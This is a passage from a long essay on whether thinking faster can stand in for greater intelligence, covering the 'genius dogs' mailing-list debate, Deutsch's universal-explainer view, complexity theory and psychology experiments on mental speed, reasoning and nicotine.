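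In Vinge's account, people's advantage over animals is itself a matter of speed. Animals, he wrote, often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while people can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. But that speed comes from a new method, testing ideas in the imagination instead of on living bodies, and speeding up natural selection would not have directly produced that method.

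### Twenty poodles

In *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) argued that even a dog's brain might do what a better mind can if it ran fast enough. His argument uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if that machine's rules are written on its tape. Any person of normal intelligence can do the same with enough scrap paper, time and patience. If everything brains do is computable, then so is everything a finite superintelligence does, and a person who worked fast enough could carry out its program by hand.

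He then described how to do it with poodles. A trainer spends a few months teaching twenty of them the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and paw pushes as output. Someone then copies their brains into a very fast computer simulation. The instructions are on the tape, so the dogs need not remember them. Bored dogs make mistakes, but all twenty will not get bored at once, so the majority's answer counts and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The simulated dogs can perform amazing feats if the program they run is a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

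Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered that whether a sped-up brain is superintelligent depends on how one defines "intelligence". It is if intelligence means computing operations per second, but not under the definition he preferred. He thought it made no difference whether a human, a dog or a robot carried out the operations, because only the program could be intelligent or not. He compared the whole question to whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound, a puzzle he used eleven years later to explain tabooing words.

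Anders Sandberg (1997), in a reply with the same title, distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He wrote that speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence, and that an uploaded dog remains a dog even if it lives for millennia. Qualitative intelligence is very nearly the capacity sense, and quantitative intelligence is very nearly the speed sense.

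The most damaging reply came from the programmer Hal Finney (1997), again under the same title. He argued that anyone who gives the poodles a superintelligent program has assumed that a superintelligence already exists, when the interesting question is how hard it would be to create one. He asked what would become of a person who thought a million times faster but had only their own powers of reasoning. A year earlier, he had argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they tried. He suggested testing this by giving an average person unlimited time to solve hard puzzles from Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, though he saw that cheating might be hard to prevent.

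Bostrom (1997), in his own *Re: Genius dogs*, conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent and that his message had been rather silly. But he still thought that a general algorithm for intelligence might be simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope, and that nobody had found it because it would be too inefficient to be useful. He therefore answered yes to Finney's question, provided that the sped-up person was motivated, could cope with a world that seemed almost frozen, and had learned one such algorithm beforehand.

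The last condition goes beyond Finney's question, which was about native powers alone, but the concession may be smaller than it looks. A contributor signing as The Low Golden Willow (1997) pointed out in the same thread that people already have an algorithm of this kind, which is to do a bunch of things, see what happens, pick what worked best and repeat. A year later Brent Allsop (1998), in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, made a similar point about evolution, which eventually produced dogs and people from molecules less intelligent than any dog.

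So speed can in principle make up for almost any lack of capacity, as long as the process keeps what works and builds on it. One practical limit is the amount of computation required. A later *Re: Genius Dogs* (Bostrom, 1997) quotes Finney's point that anyone who wanted to get intelligence by simulating evolution would have to simulate much of the biosphere as well as the brains, which he thought would multiply the work by ten thousand or a hundred thousand because of volume alone. Another limit is that a mind that finds things by trial and error must either run its trials in the world, where thinking faster does not speed them up, or know enough to simulate them accurately.

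### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, believes that a human mind with enough extra speed and memory could match any other mind. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the brain can run any program that any computer can, within limits of speed and memory, and that people can extend both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

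The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something else, then part of the world cannot be explained, and he regards that claim as tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural. He thinks people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that anyone can explain.

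The half about computation is well supported. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that many people master formal systems that are provably universal, which they could not do if their own minds were not universal. It also notes that some universal Turing machines have fewer than two dozen rules. A universal system can express every possible computation, so no addition could let it express more.

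But this kind of universality requires very little intelligence. If poodles can learn which paw to push, a group of them with enough tape is universal too, yet nobody expects them to explain quantum theory unaided. Deutsch agrees that something else separates people from animals, and he thinks the difference is in the software. He told Patel that an ape could probably hold a fully human intellect after intricate changes to its neurons, which is much the same idea as Vinge's rewired dog. Neither of them expects human-level thought from an unaltered animal whose mind merely runs faster. They disagree about whether anything could surpass people in the way people surpass dogs.

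Readers of *The Beginning of Infinity* have raised several objections in the comments under *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. One argued that a universal machine needs unlimited memory and brains are finite, so some theories must be too large for anyone to hold in mind. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it. That answers the objection about storage, but storing a theory in a library does not make anyone understand it. One commenter remarked that, given an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably work out a certain unimaginably large number by following the rules, and would understand nothing more at the end. Another wrote that in kindergarten he could have performed every operation of formal logic without knowing why, but could not have worked out a step he had forgotten.

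Patel brought up the differences between people. In a national survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults could not do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, unless they had brain damage, but that some would first have to learn much of a different culture and want to do so. This answer is consistent with the theory, but if people cannot reach an explanation because they lack the right mental software, and nobody knows how to give it to them, then their capacity is limited for every practical purpose.

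More recent writers are still divided. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a "Strong Explanatory Optimism", close to Deutsch's view, that people could understand even very advanced AI systems if they had enough time, concise explanations and memory aids. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues instead that some explanations demand more ability than any human has. Intelligence tests cannot easily settle the disagreement because, as *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) observes, they contain only tasks that people can do. High human scores are therefore weak evidence about human ability on tasks outside that range.

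The discussion so far concerns whether people can follow an explanation once they have it, but inventors have to find one first. Even if Deutsch is right, a discovery within human reach may take longer than anyone has. He makes an exception for some versions of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through many cities, which people could not solve within the age of the universe.

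### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, though it isn't necessarily faster at the tasks they can manage. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, add the condition that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind, which excludes a mind that gives brilliant answers but takes a century over each one.

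Bostrom distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. The three forms are good at different tasks at first, but any of them could eventually create the others, so in the long run all three can do the same things. This is a more careful version of the genius-dogs argument. A fast mind doesn't have to be clever enough to solve a problem if it is clever enough to design something that can. People may well be clever enough to do this, but a dog is not, however fast it thinks.

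Speed is also much easier to measure than quality. According to the summary, someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, and ten people searching together would find it only somewhat sooner, but it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses Legg and Hutter's measure as a notional scale and places superintelligence much higher on it than human-level AI, with no sharp threshold in between. Nobody can compute that measure exactly, so the scale does not provide a usable unit.

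In a lecture criticising Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubted that speed had much to do with intelligence, because enough machines working in parallel can always provide more speed. Parallel machines can speed up a search of a large memory, which splits into separate pieces, but not a long chain of reasoning in which every step needs the result of the one before. That chain gets shorter only if each step takes less time or someone finds a way to leave steps out.

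The measure that Marcus Hutter devised with Legg ignores thinking time, but in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) he notes that extra speed can lead to more intelligent decisions if the algorithm uses the extra computation well. A chess program on a faster computer can look further ahead before its time runs out, so it usually plays better. Once it plays perfectly, more speed can only make it move sooner. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly. Extra speed doesn't help the dog in this way because, unlike the chess program, it has no procedure for choosing moves that would improve with more time.

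### Trying every option

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, can show how much speed helps. If a door opens only when n switches are all in the right position, there are 2^n possible settings. A machine that tries a billion settings a second can get through every setting of 54 switches within a year, and a machine a million times faster can manage 74. Each extra switch doubles the work, as each extra variable does in 3-SAT. A million-fold speed-up is just under twenty doublings, so it lets a machine handle about twenty more switches in the same time, however many it could handle before. Speed is no help with a thousand switches, because the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check 2^1000 possibilities, as Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers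 Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

Now suppose a notice beside the panel lists a thousand rules, each stating whether an odd or even number of switches in some group are on, and that together the rules determine the answer. Someone who knows a little algebra can use one rule to express one switch in terms of others, substitute that into the remaining rules, and repeat until one switch is left. For n switches, this takes about n^3 simple steps, or a billion for a thousand switches. The original machine can finish in a second using this method, while the machine that is a million times faster but tries every setting would not finish in any practical amount of time.

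A better method helps only if the problem gives it some information to use. If a panel of switches gives no sign until every switch is right, and nothing else hints at the correct setting, even the best mind imaginable can only try settings one after another, and only speed helps. Many problems give a better method something to use but still take a lot of steps. For example, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors by trying every possible divisor takes about 2^n steps. Aaronson gives about 2^√n for the best method with a proven running time, and about 2^(n^(1/3)) for the fastest known method, if certain conjectures hold. A million-fold speed-up would have subtracted only about 20 from the exponent, whereas mathematicians replaced n with roughly its cube root, though the number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial.

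Much better methods may exist for a huge range of problems. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about searching for mathematical proofs up to n symbols long. Checking every string takes exponential time. If a machine could do the search in time proportional to n or n², Gödel wrote, it could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. His question became the problem of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody has settled it, but nearly all complexity theorists assume the answer is no. If they are right, even a better mind will have no fast method for the hardest of these problems in general, and it will have to look for special cases it can exploit.

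Speed also adds little to the search for a better method if the search is exhaustive. If a mind looked for ideas by trying every possible string of bits, a million-fold speed-up would let it search strings about 20 bits longer in the same time, or two and a half characters of ordinary computer text. A fast mind would therefore need a good way to choose what to try. People have one in analogies, partial results and their predecessors' work, though complexity theory does not establish how good it is.

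*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation that gives a rough idea of when good choices matter. On an easy task, where even random choices soon succeeded, a superintelligent searcher was only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. On a task with 75% noise, it was 7.5 times as fast, because it needed only 13 steps, up from 12, while the ordinary searcher wasted a lot of effort on unproductive hypotheses. The figures depend on the simulation's setup, but as one would expect, judgement helps most when there are many bad options, which is also when added speed helps least.

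### What fits into a lifetime

Aaronson also explains why a difference of degree can become a difference in kind. A person can read a 400-page book but can't read every possible 400-page book, even though the activity is the same. Suppose a proof would take an ordinary mathematician 10,000 years of thought, with each step depending on the last. No mathematician will finish it, but a mind that works the same way a million times faster will finish in under four days.

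A mind that is only faster can solve a problem that people could not solve in the same amount of time, though it takes as many steps of thought as they would have needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered only five years ago.

A civilisation is less limited by time than a person is. If the work divides well, a thousand mathematicians can do 10,000 years of it in ten, and if it does not, each generation can still start from the notes of the last. Technology has always depended on projects that no one could finish alone, so a project that takes longer than a lifetime can still be within human reach. Speed matters most when the work is hard to divide or hand on, or when someone needs the answer soon.

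Speed also matters only while the mind needs nothing from outside. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, noted that running a copy of a human brain a million times faster in an ordinary environment would not work, since everything around it would seem a million times slower. One second would feel like eleven and a half days. The proteins that Yudkowsky's imagined AI orders with a 72-hour turnaround would seem to take more than 8,000 years to arrive. Few chemists can get as far without observations or experiments as mathematicians often do.

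### Counting evidence instead of hours

In the same essay Bostrom asked how much input a superintelligence would need to rediscover the greatest human inventions, and how important data, theory and intellectual capacity are relative to one another. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* addresses a similar question about physics. Einstein spent years on general relativity, his theory of gravity, but Yudkowsky considers him fast because he needed so little evidence.

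Einstein began with the idea that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, which led him to special relativity. He then tried to extend it to acceleration. Physicists already knew that the mass that makes an object hard to push exactly equals the mass that makes it heavy. Einstein took this as a sign that gravity is a kind of inertia, so that the Earth follows the nearest thing to a straight line through a spacetime curved by the Sun. He learned the mathematics of curved spaces, wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, and found that it accounted for a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit.

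Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists reached the equations of general relativity by repeatedly correcting Newton's theory. They added one correction for Mercury's orbit, another when atomic clocks in aeroplanes ran slightly fast, and more for other observations, until somebody noticed that one simple theory would replace them all. These physicists would insist that no one could have found that theory without all that data. Einstein did so because he studied what the known laws of physics had in common, which ruled out most of the candidates for the next law.

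Picking out one hypothesis from 100 million equally likely ones takes at least about 27 bits of evidence, because each bit halves the number of possibilities and 27 halvings are enough to reduce 100 million to one. A better mind needs the same amount of evidence, but it may find it in facts that everyone else has already recorded and set aside.

The essay simplified the history. In the comments, Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein took a long detour between 1913 and 1915, when he gave up one of his main principles, and returned to it partly because his equations gave a figure for Mercury that was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Another commenter added that Einstein at first miscalculated how far the Sun bends starlight, and that a series of accidents kept astronomers from testing the wrong figure before he corrected it. A third asked what share of the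 scientists who reason this way turn out to be right, and Yudkowsky had himself warned that history records the ones who got there first. So thought can replace some data, but even Einstein needed a measurement to correct his course, though it was an old one that required no new experiment.

*Einstein's Speed* does not answer Finney's question, which here is whether an ordinary physicist with a million times as long to think would have found the theory. Speed would have shortened much of what Einstein did in those years, such as learning the mathematics. But one commenter argued that the hard part was questioning assumptions that every other physicist took for granted, such as that space is flat. A mind that never questions them could spend a million years refining the corrections to Newton's theory.

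The amount of evidence each test provides also helps determine how many rounds of building and testing are needed, which the proponent and the objector disagreed about. Suppose that one design out of 100 million works. An engineer who builds them one at a time, and learns from each only whether it works, will need about 50 million prototypes on average. An engineer who can devise tests that each rule out half of the remaining designs will need 27 tests. If each test can give a thousand distinguishable readings, and the engineer can make each reading point to a different group of designs, three tests are enough. Thinking faster may help the first engineer devise such tests if all that requires is a long calculation. But two of these readings can distinguish at most a million designs, so no engineer, however fast or brilliant, can be sure of finding the right one in fewer than three rounds.

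## Experiments on mental speed and ability in people

Psychologists can check whether people who think faster also solve harder problems. They can also give people a drug that makes them slightly quicker for a few hours and see whether their test scores rise. These tests are indirect, because nobody can run an ordinary physicist's brain a million times faster to see whether it arrives at general relativity.

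### Separating speed from level

In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton opened a laboratory in a London museum, where he measured visitors' reaction times, senses and grip strength. He expected people with quicker reactions to have higher mental ability. According to *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020), his measurements were too imprecise and his statistical methods too limited to reveal any connection.

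The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell proposed a standard set of ten mental tests in 1890. They took about an hour and ranged from squeezing a spring to remembering letters after one hearing. Cattell timed how quickly people reacted to a sound and how quickly they named colours. *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests* (Wissler, 1901) compared measurements of this kind with the college standing of students in New York and found almost no connection. However, students at one college are a select group, and their narrow range of ability makes any correlation harder to see.

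Edward Thorndike, another American psychologist, distinguished between the difficulty of the tasks a person can manage, the number of tasks they can manage, and their speed. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* describes his theory that if two people can answer the same questions correctly, the one who answers sooner is more intelligent. Difficulty here corresponds to intelligence as capacity, while speed serves mainly to rank people of equal capacity. By the mid-twentieth century, researchers who varied the time pressure in tests had found that speed and difficulty behaved like two different abilities.

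*Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* gives the classical definition of a pure speed test as one with tasks so simple that anyone could solve them given enough time. A pure test of level has no time limit and gets harder until people fail. Many intelligence tests fall between the two, because psychologists who began testing large groups in the 1910s needed everyone to finish together.

In Raven's matrices, a widely used test of reasoning, each puzzle is a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker chooses the figure that completes the pattern. The test's designers opposed time limits, comparing them to giving people a fixed time to show how high they can jump while insisting that everyone start at the lowest bar.

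Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, gave 18 of the harder Raven puzzles to 295 French undergraduates. About a third had no time limit, a third had 20 minutes and a third had ten. Students without a limit took 12 minutes on average and almost all finished within 20, so a 20-minute limit should have lowered hardly anyone's score. But students with that limit hurried from the first puzzle, finished in ten minutes on average, and scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than those without one, a difference of about five points on most IQ scales.

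The ten-minute group did worse still, although 84 of its 99 members attempted every puzzle. Students with a time limit were also less accurate than students without one who spent the same time on the same puzzle, so the limit affected how they thought as well as how long they spent. Time limits usually change people's rankings little. But a timed score mixes speed with level, which matters when researchers study how closely intelligence and speed are related.

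### What quick reactions predict

Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed fifty years of research on how intelligence relates to mental speed, covering 172 studies and 53,542 people. The average correlation between measures of the two was −0.24, which is negative because people with higher scores tended to have shorter times. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* reports that the review's correlations for reaction time ranged from −0.22 when people respond to a single signal to −0.4 when they must choose among eight responses.

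A correlation of −0.24 means that people who react one standard deviation faster score 0.24 standard deviations higher on average, or between three and four IQ points. If reaction times and scores both follow a bell curve, the quicker of two people picked at random has the higher score about 58% of the time, or 63% if the correlation is −0.4. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with differences in speed, which is about 6% at −0.24 and 16% at −0.4.

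These figures may understate the connection. A reaction time includes seeing the signal, deciding and moving a finger, and only part of that has much to do with thinking. To time the stages separately, Schubert and her colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's scalps during three tasks. Schubert and Frischkorn report that the timing of later responses, which reflect judging the signal and updating memory, explained about 80% of the variation in intelligence. People with high scores showed no advantage in the earliest responses, which reflect sensory processing.

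Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, reached a similar conclusion without recording brain activity. Their 200 participants took a timed reasoning test and then pressed a key when a plus sign appeared in a rectangle on a screen. The screen showed one, two or four rectangles, each with its own key. Response time and reasoning correlated at −0.42, or −0.32 after Borter and colleagues statistically removed the effect of the test's time limit. They then separated each person's basic response time from the extra time they needed as the number of rectangles grew. Basic response time had almost no correlation with reasoning (−0.07), while the extra time correlated at −0.48. People who reasoned better were therefore quicker mainly at the part of the task that required a decision.

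Even that may not be speed in the sense of doing the same thing in less time. Psychologists often describe a simple decision with a diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. The drift rate is the average rate at which the evidence moves towards the right answer. Schubert and Frischkorn cite correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rates and intelligence, far higher than those for raw reaction times.

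Suppose someone gives the right answer 88% of the time. If their whole decision process ran twice as fast, evidence and noise would both accumulate twice as fast, so they would decide in half the time and still be right 88% of the time. If only their drift rate doubled, because they extracted more from each glance, they would be right 98% of the time and decide about 37% sooner. A high drift rate therefore makes people quicker partly because they are better at the task, so its strong correlation with intelligence is poor evidence that intelligence is speed.

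The direction of cause is uncertain for other reasons too. Quick processing may improve reasoning, perhaps because people can use what they hold in mind before it fades. People who reason well may need less time because they see what a task requires. A third factor, such as well-insulated nerve fibres or alertness on the day, may improve both. Sheppard and Vernon found that much of the correlation reflects shared genetic influences, but the same genes could affect speed and reasoning by separate routes.

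The best evidence that speed is a cause comes from studies that follow children as they grow. Schubert and Frischkorn describe research where the condition of the brain's white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect its regions, predicted later changes in processing speed. Those changes predicted growth in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, which in turn predicted growth in reasoning. This order fits the theory, but these studies cannot rule out a common cause of all the changes. Training people to be faster also does not seem to improve their performance on tasks they have not practised, which counts against the theory.

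### Speeding people up with nicotine

An experiment can get round this difficulty by changing people's speed and, as far as possible, nothing else. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tried to do this with nicotine. Each participant wore a nicotine patch on one occasion and a placebo patch on another, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. Comparing people with themselves removes all lasting differences between people, including genes and schooling.

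The participants did the psychologist Saul Sternberg's memory-scanning task. They memorised a short list of digits, then saw a single digit and indicated as quickly as possible whether it had been on the list. The experimenters also timed the P3, one of the brain's later electrical responses. Participants took intelligence tests under both conditions.

Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, in *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, report these results for 47 participants.

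| Measure | F(1,43) | p | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time (shorter with nicotine) | 5.29 | 0.026 | 0.08 |
| P3 timing (earlier with nicotine) | 7.32 | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| Intelligence test score | 3.25 | 0.078 | 0.05 |

F compares the difference between nicotine and placebo with the random variation in the data. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine had no effect, and ω² estimates the share of variation due to the drug. Psychologists conventionally count a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. By that rule, there was evidence that nicotine made people faster, but not that it changed their test scores. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the result contradicts theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggested that some structural property of the brain produces both.

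That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The p-value of 0.078 for test scores is weak evidence of a change, not evidence that there was none. Relative to random variation, the difference in test scores was nearly four-fifths as large as the difference in reaction times, yet only the difference in reaction times counts as an effect. The abstract gives the size of the difference in scores but not its direction.

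The experiment was also too small to detect the benefit that an ordinary version of the speed theory predicts. If a person's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.8, an experiment with 47 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about four IQ points and will usually miss smaller ones. Nicotine does not speed people up much. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*, which combined 41 placebo-controlled studies, found benefits of 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations on the abilities that improved.

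At the top of that range, if the whole correlation of −0.4 between reaction time and intelligence exists because speed causes intelligence, the expected gain is 0.44 × 0.4 × 15, or about 2.6 IQ points. With the average correlation of −0.24, it is about 1.6 points. An experiment of this size would probably fail to detect either gain.

The result counts more heavily against the strongest version of the theory. If the timing of the brain's later responses determined 80% of the variation in intelligence, the correlation would be about 0.9, and a speed-up of 0.44 standard deviations would raise scores by almost six points, which the experiment would probably have detected. Even then, a speed-up at the bottom of the range would have raised scores by only about two points.

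Nicotine is also an imperfect way to change speed alone. *Prompt but inefficient*, by Vangkilde, Bundesen and Coull, points out that most studies measure nicotine's benefits by how fast people press a button, so some of the improvement may be in the movement. The earlier P3 suggests that the patches did more than speed up movement, because the P3 is a response in the brain. But nicotine may also impair attention. ScienceNordic reports that when Vangkilde tested 24 non-smokers on accuracy instead of speed, they did better without nicotine at attending to red letters and ignoring blue ones. A drug that speeds people up and makes them more distractible could leave their test scores unchanged even if speed alone would have raised them.

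An earlier experiment had raised hopes that nicotine would improve intelligence. Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1995) found in *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* that smoking a cigarette shortened people's inspection time, which is how long they need to see a simple figure to judge it correctly. They were interested in inspection time because it correlates with IQ. The patch experiment shows why it is risky to infer higher intelligence from shorter inspection time, since nicotine can improve something that correlates with intelligence without clearly improving intelligence.

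A patch also cannot reproduce the effects of a lifetime of being quick. A child who takes in slightly more of every lesson may know a great deal more by the age of twenty, and the studies of development suggest that speed matters most while abilities are forming. Schubert and Frischkorn themselves think that a change in brain chemistry cannot easily alter the relevant properties of brain networks. Evidence for the structure they favour is still modest. *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.18 between average reaction time and the state of the white matter.

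### Taking longer over hard problems

*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) found that the most intelligent people do not finish first on every kind of problem, as they would if intelligence were speed. The paper analysed results from 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. The participants had taken two tests of simple speed and an untimed set of 24 matrix puzzles that grew steadily harder.

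People with higher general intelligence were faster on the speed tests, as usual. On the puzzles, however, people who solved more took longer over their correct answers, and the correlation between the number solved and the typical time was 0.72. This could have been an artefact, because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so weaker solvers never reach the puzzles that take longest. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately and found that high scorers were faster on the first eight and slower on the other sixteen.

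Some of that difference may come from guessing. Test-takers choose from a list of answers, so a low scorer who gets one of the hardest puzzles right may have guessed quickly and been lucky. Such guesses would make high scorers look slow by comparison.

Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of the brains of 650 participants to explain the pattern. In the models, decision circuits with less synchronised input reached an answer early, while those with more synchronised input gathered evidence for longer and made fewer mistakes. The mechanism is plausible, but the link to real people is weak. The correlation between how closely a person's brain regions worked together and how long that person spent on the puzzles was only 0.13. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that a great many other mechanisms might fit the data.

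High scorers take longer on hard puzzles in more than one data set. When Gonthier's students had no time limit, those with higher scores, better working memory or a greater liking for hard thinking spent longer on the difficult puzzles in particular. The pattern mostly disappeared when they had only ten minutes for the test. *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* (2025) found that from about the seventeenth Raven puzzle onwards, the time spent on each puzzle rose more steeply for more able people than for others. It also cites earlier work in which the best performers spent about three times as long on difficult puzzles as the worst.

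Eye movements show what people do with the extra time. Von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, tracked the eyes of 300 people as they solved a mix of easy and hard matrix puzzles. Better reasoners spent a larger share of their time on the puzzle itself before turning to the possible answers, and they switched between the two less often, because they were working out what the missing figure had to be. Weaker reasoners were more inclined to try each option to see whether it looked right. Better reasoners also adapted their approach more as the puzzles changed.

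Persistence is part of the explanation. *Task Engagement in Matrix Reasoning Performance* (2026) compared 458 people in China and the United Kingdom, and found that the Chinese participants were slower, more accurate and more willing to keep working on a hard puzzle. *Faster ≠ Smarter* (2023) reports that more able children take longer even when their answers are wrong, especially when the difficulty suits their ability. People may therefore take longer partly because they are less willing to give up, and not only because correct answers need more time.

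Other results show that slowness is not a reliable sign of intelligence. *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* (2025) describes research on how the chance of solving a matrix puzzle varies with the time spent on it. Among abler people, quicker work went with more success, and a later analysis found this pattern again in nine of ten samples. Among less able people, quicker work did not go with more success, and slower work may have gone with slightly more. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* (2023) reports that ability and speed correlate positively on some complex tasks and negatively on others.

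These findings are compatible. An able person finishes soon after seeing the rule but keeps looking when they don't see it, so their longest attempts often end in failure. A weaker solver may give up or guess early, which lowers their average time without giving them more correct answers. Comparing two people on a hard puzzle is therefore different from comparing one person's good and bad attempts.

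Total time is also a poor measure of how fast someone thinks. Suppose one person solves a puzzle in 60 steps of half a second each, and another gives up after 20 steps of 0.8 seconds. The solver takes 30 seconds and the other takes 16, although the solver is faster at every step. High scorers may likewise think faster but take more steps. If so, Schirner's result is compatible with the old correlation between intelligence and reaction time, and speed may be one reason high scorers can take so many steps.

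### Speed as a definition

This evidence makes speed a poor definition of intelligence. Reaction times and reasoning scores correlate too weakly to share a name by Bridgman's standard, and the highest scorers on hard puzzles are often the last to finish. Even if intelligence is whatever the tests measure, as Boring held, the tests measure much besides speed.

The speed definition compares how long two people take to reach the same conclusion, so it doesn't cover hard puzzles that one of them never solves. A psychologist could record the failure as a very long time. But most of Gonthier's students who had no time limit still stopped within 20 minutes, and they got only about a third of the last six puzzles right.

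Speed could still be one component of intelligence, as in the ten-part definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, or one of its causes. The nicotine experiment does not exclude a modest causal effect, and the studies of children give some reason to expect one. But all of this evidence concerns small differences in speed. The objector on LessWrong asked what would happen if people could think their current thoughts in half the time, which is a far larger change than nicotine patches or cigarettes produce.

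No one in these studies invented anything, either. The writer of a matrix puzzle already knows the answer and puts everything needed to find it on one page. Solving it takes minutes and requires no materials, colleagues or prototypes. Test scores do predict some achievements outside the laboratory. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* cites an analysis in which schoolchildren's grades correlated 0.44 with scores on non-verbal tests such as Raven's and 0.53 with scores on verbal tests, which draw more on what children have already learned. Both figures are corrected for measurement error. But schoolwork, too, mostly involves finding answers that somebody else already has. An inventor has to find out which problem is worth solving, and often learns whether an answer is right only by building it.

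## Experiments on improving a device without understanding it

Experimenters can study a small part of invention in the laboratory by giving people a device, letting them change it and testing each change. Since 2019 several teams have done this with a weighted wheel that rolls down a slope. They wanted to know whether people make the wheel faster because they come to understand it, or because each person starts from what worked for the previous person.

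### Two explanations of a good bow

A good bow is hard to design because its features affect one another. For example, someone who adjusts the string to make arrows fly faster may accidentally increase the vibration and make the bow worse overall (Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*).

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes two rival accounts of how people came to have such tools. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, people plan and grasp cause and effect far better than other animals do, and used these abilities to devise tools for almost every environment on Earth. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, even early tools were too intricate for any individual to design. People copied what worked and kept small changes that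 helped, and after many generations they had good bows, whether or not anyone knew why the bows worked well. The cognitive hypothesis is close to premise 4 in the capacity sense. The cultural hypothesis is close to what the objector and the sceptic on LessWrong said about tinkering and a kind of evolution.

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) defend a version of the cognitive account in *The elephant in the room*. They argue that technology accumulates because people have "technical reasoning", an ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife has learned that cutting takes a sharp, hard thing and a softer one. They can apply this to a saw and a plank, though they might struggle to put it into words, and can imagine the cut before making it. Osiurak and Reynaud distinguish this ability from the reasoning that Raven's matrices measure. That reasoning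 needs no deep understanding of physical constraints, and they associate it with a different part of the brain. If they are right, the test scores that psychologists compare with reaction times may be a poor measure of technical ability.

They accept a point the cultural school often makes, that nobody is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat, but they add that everyone has the intelligence to acquire each piece of that knowledge.

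### A wheel with four weights

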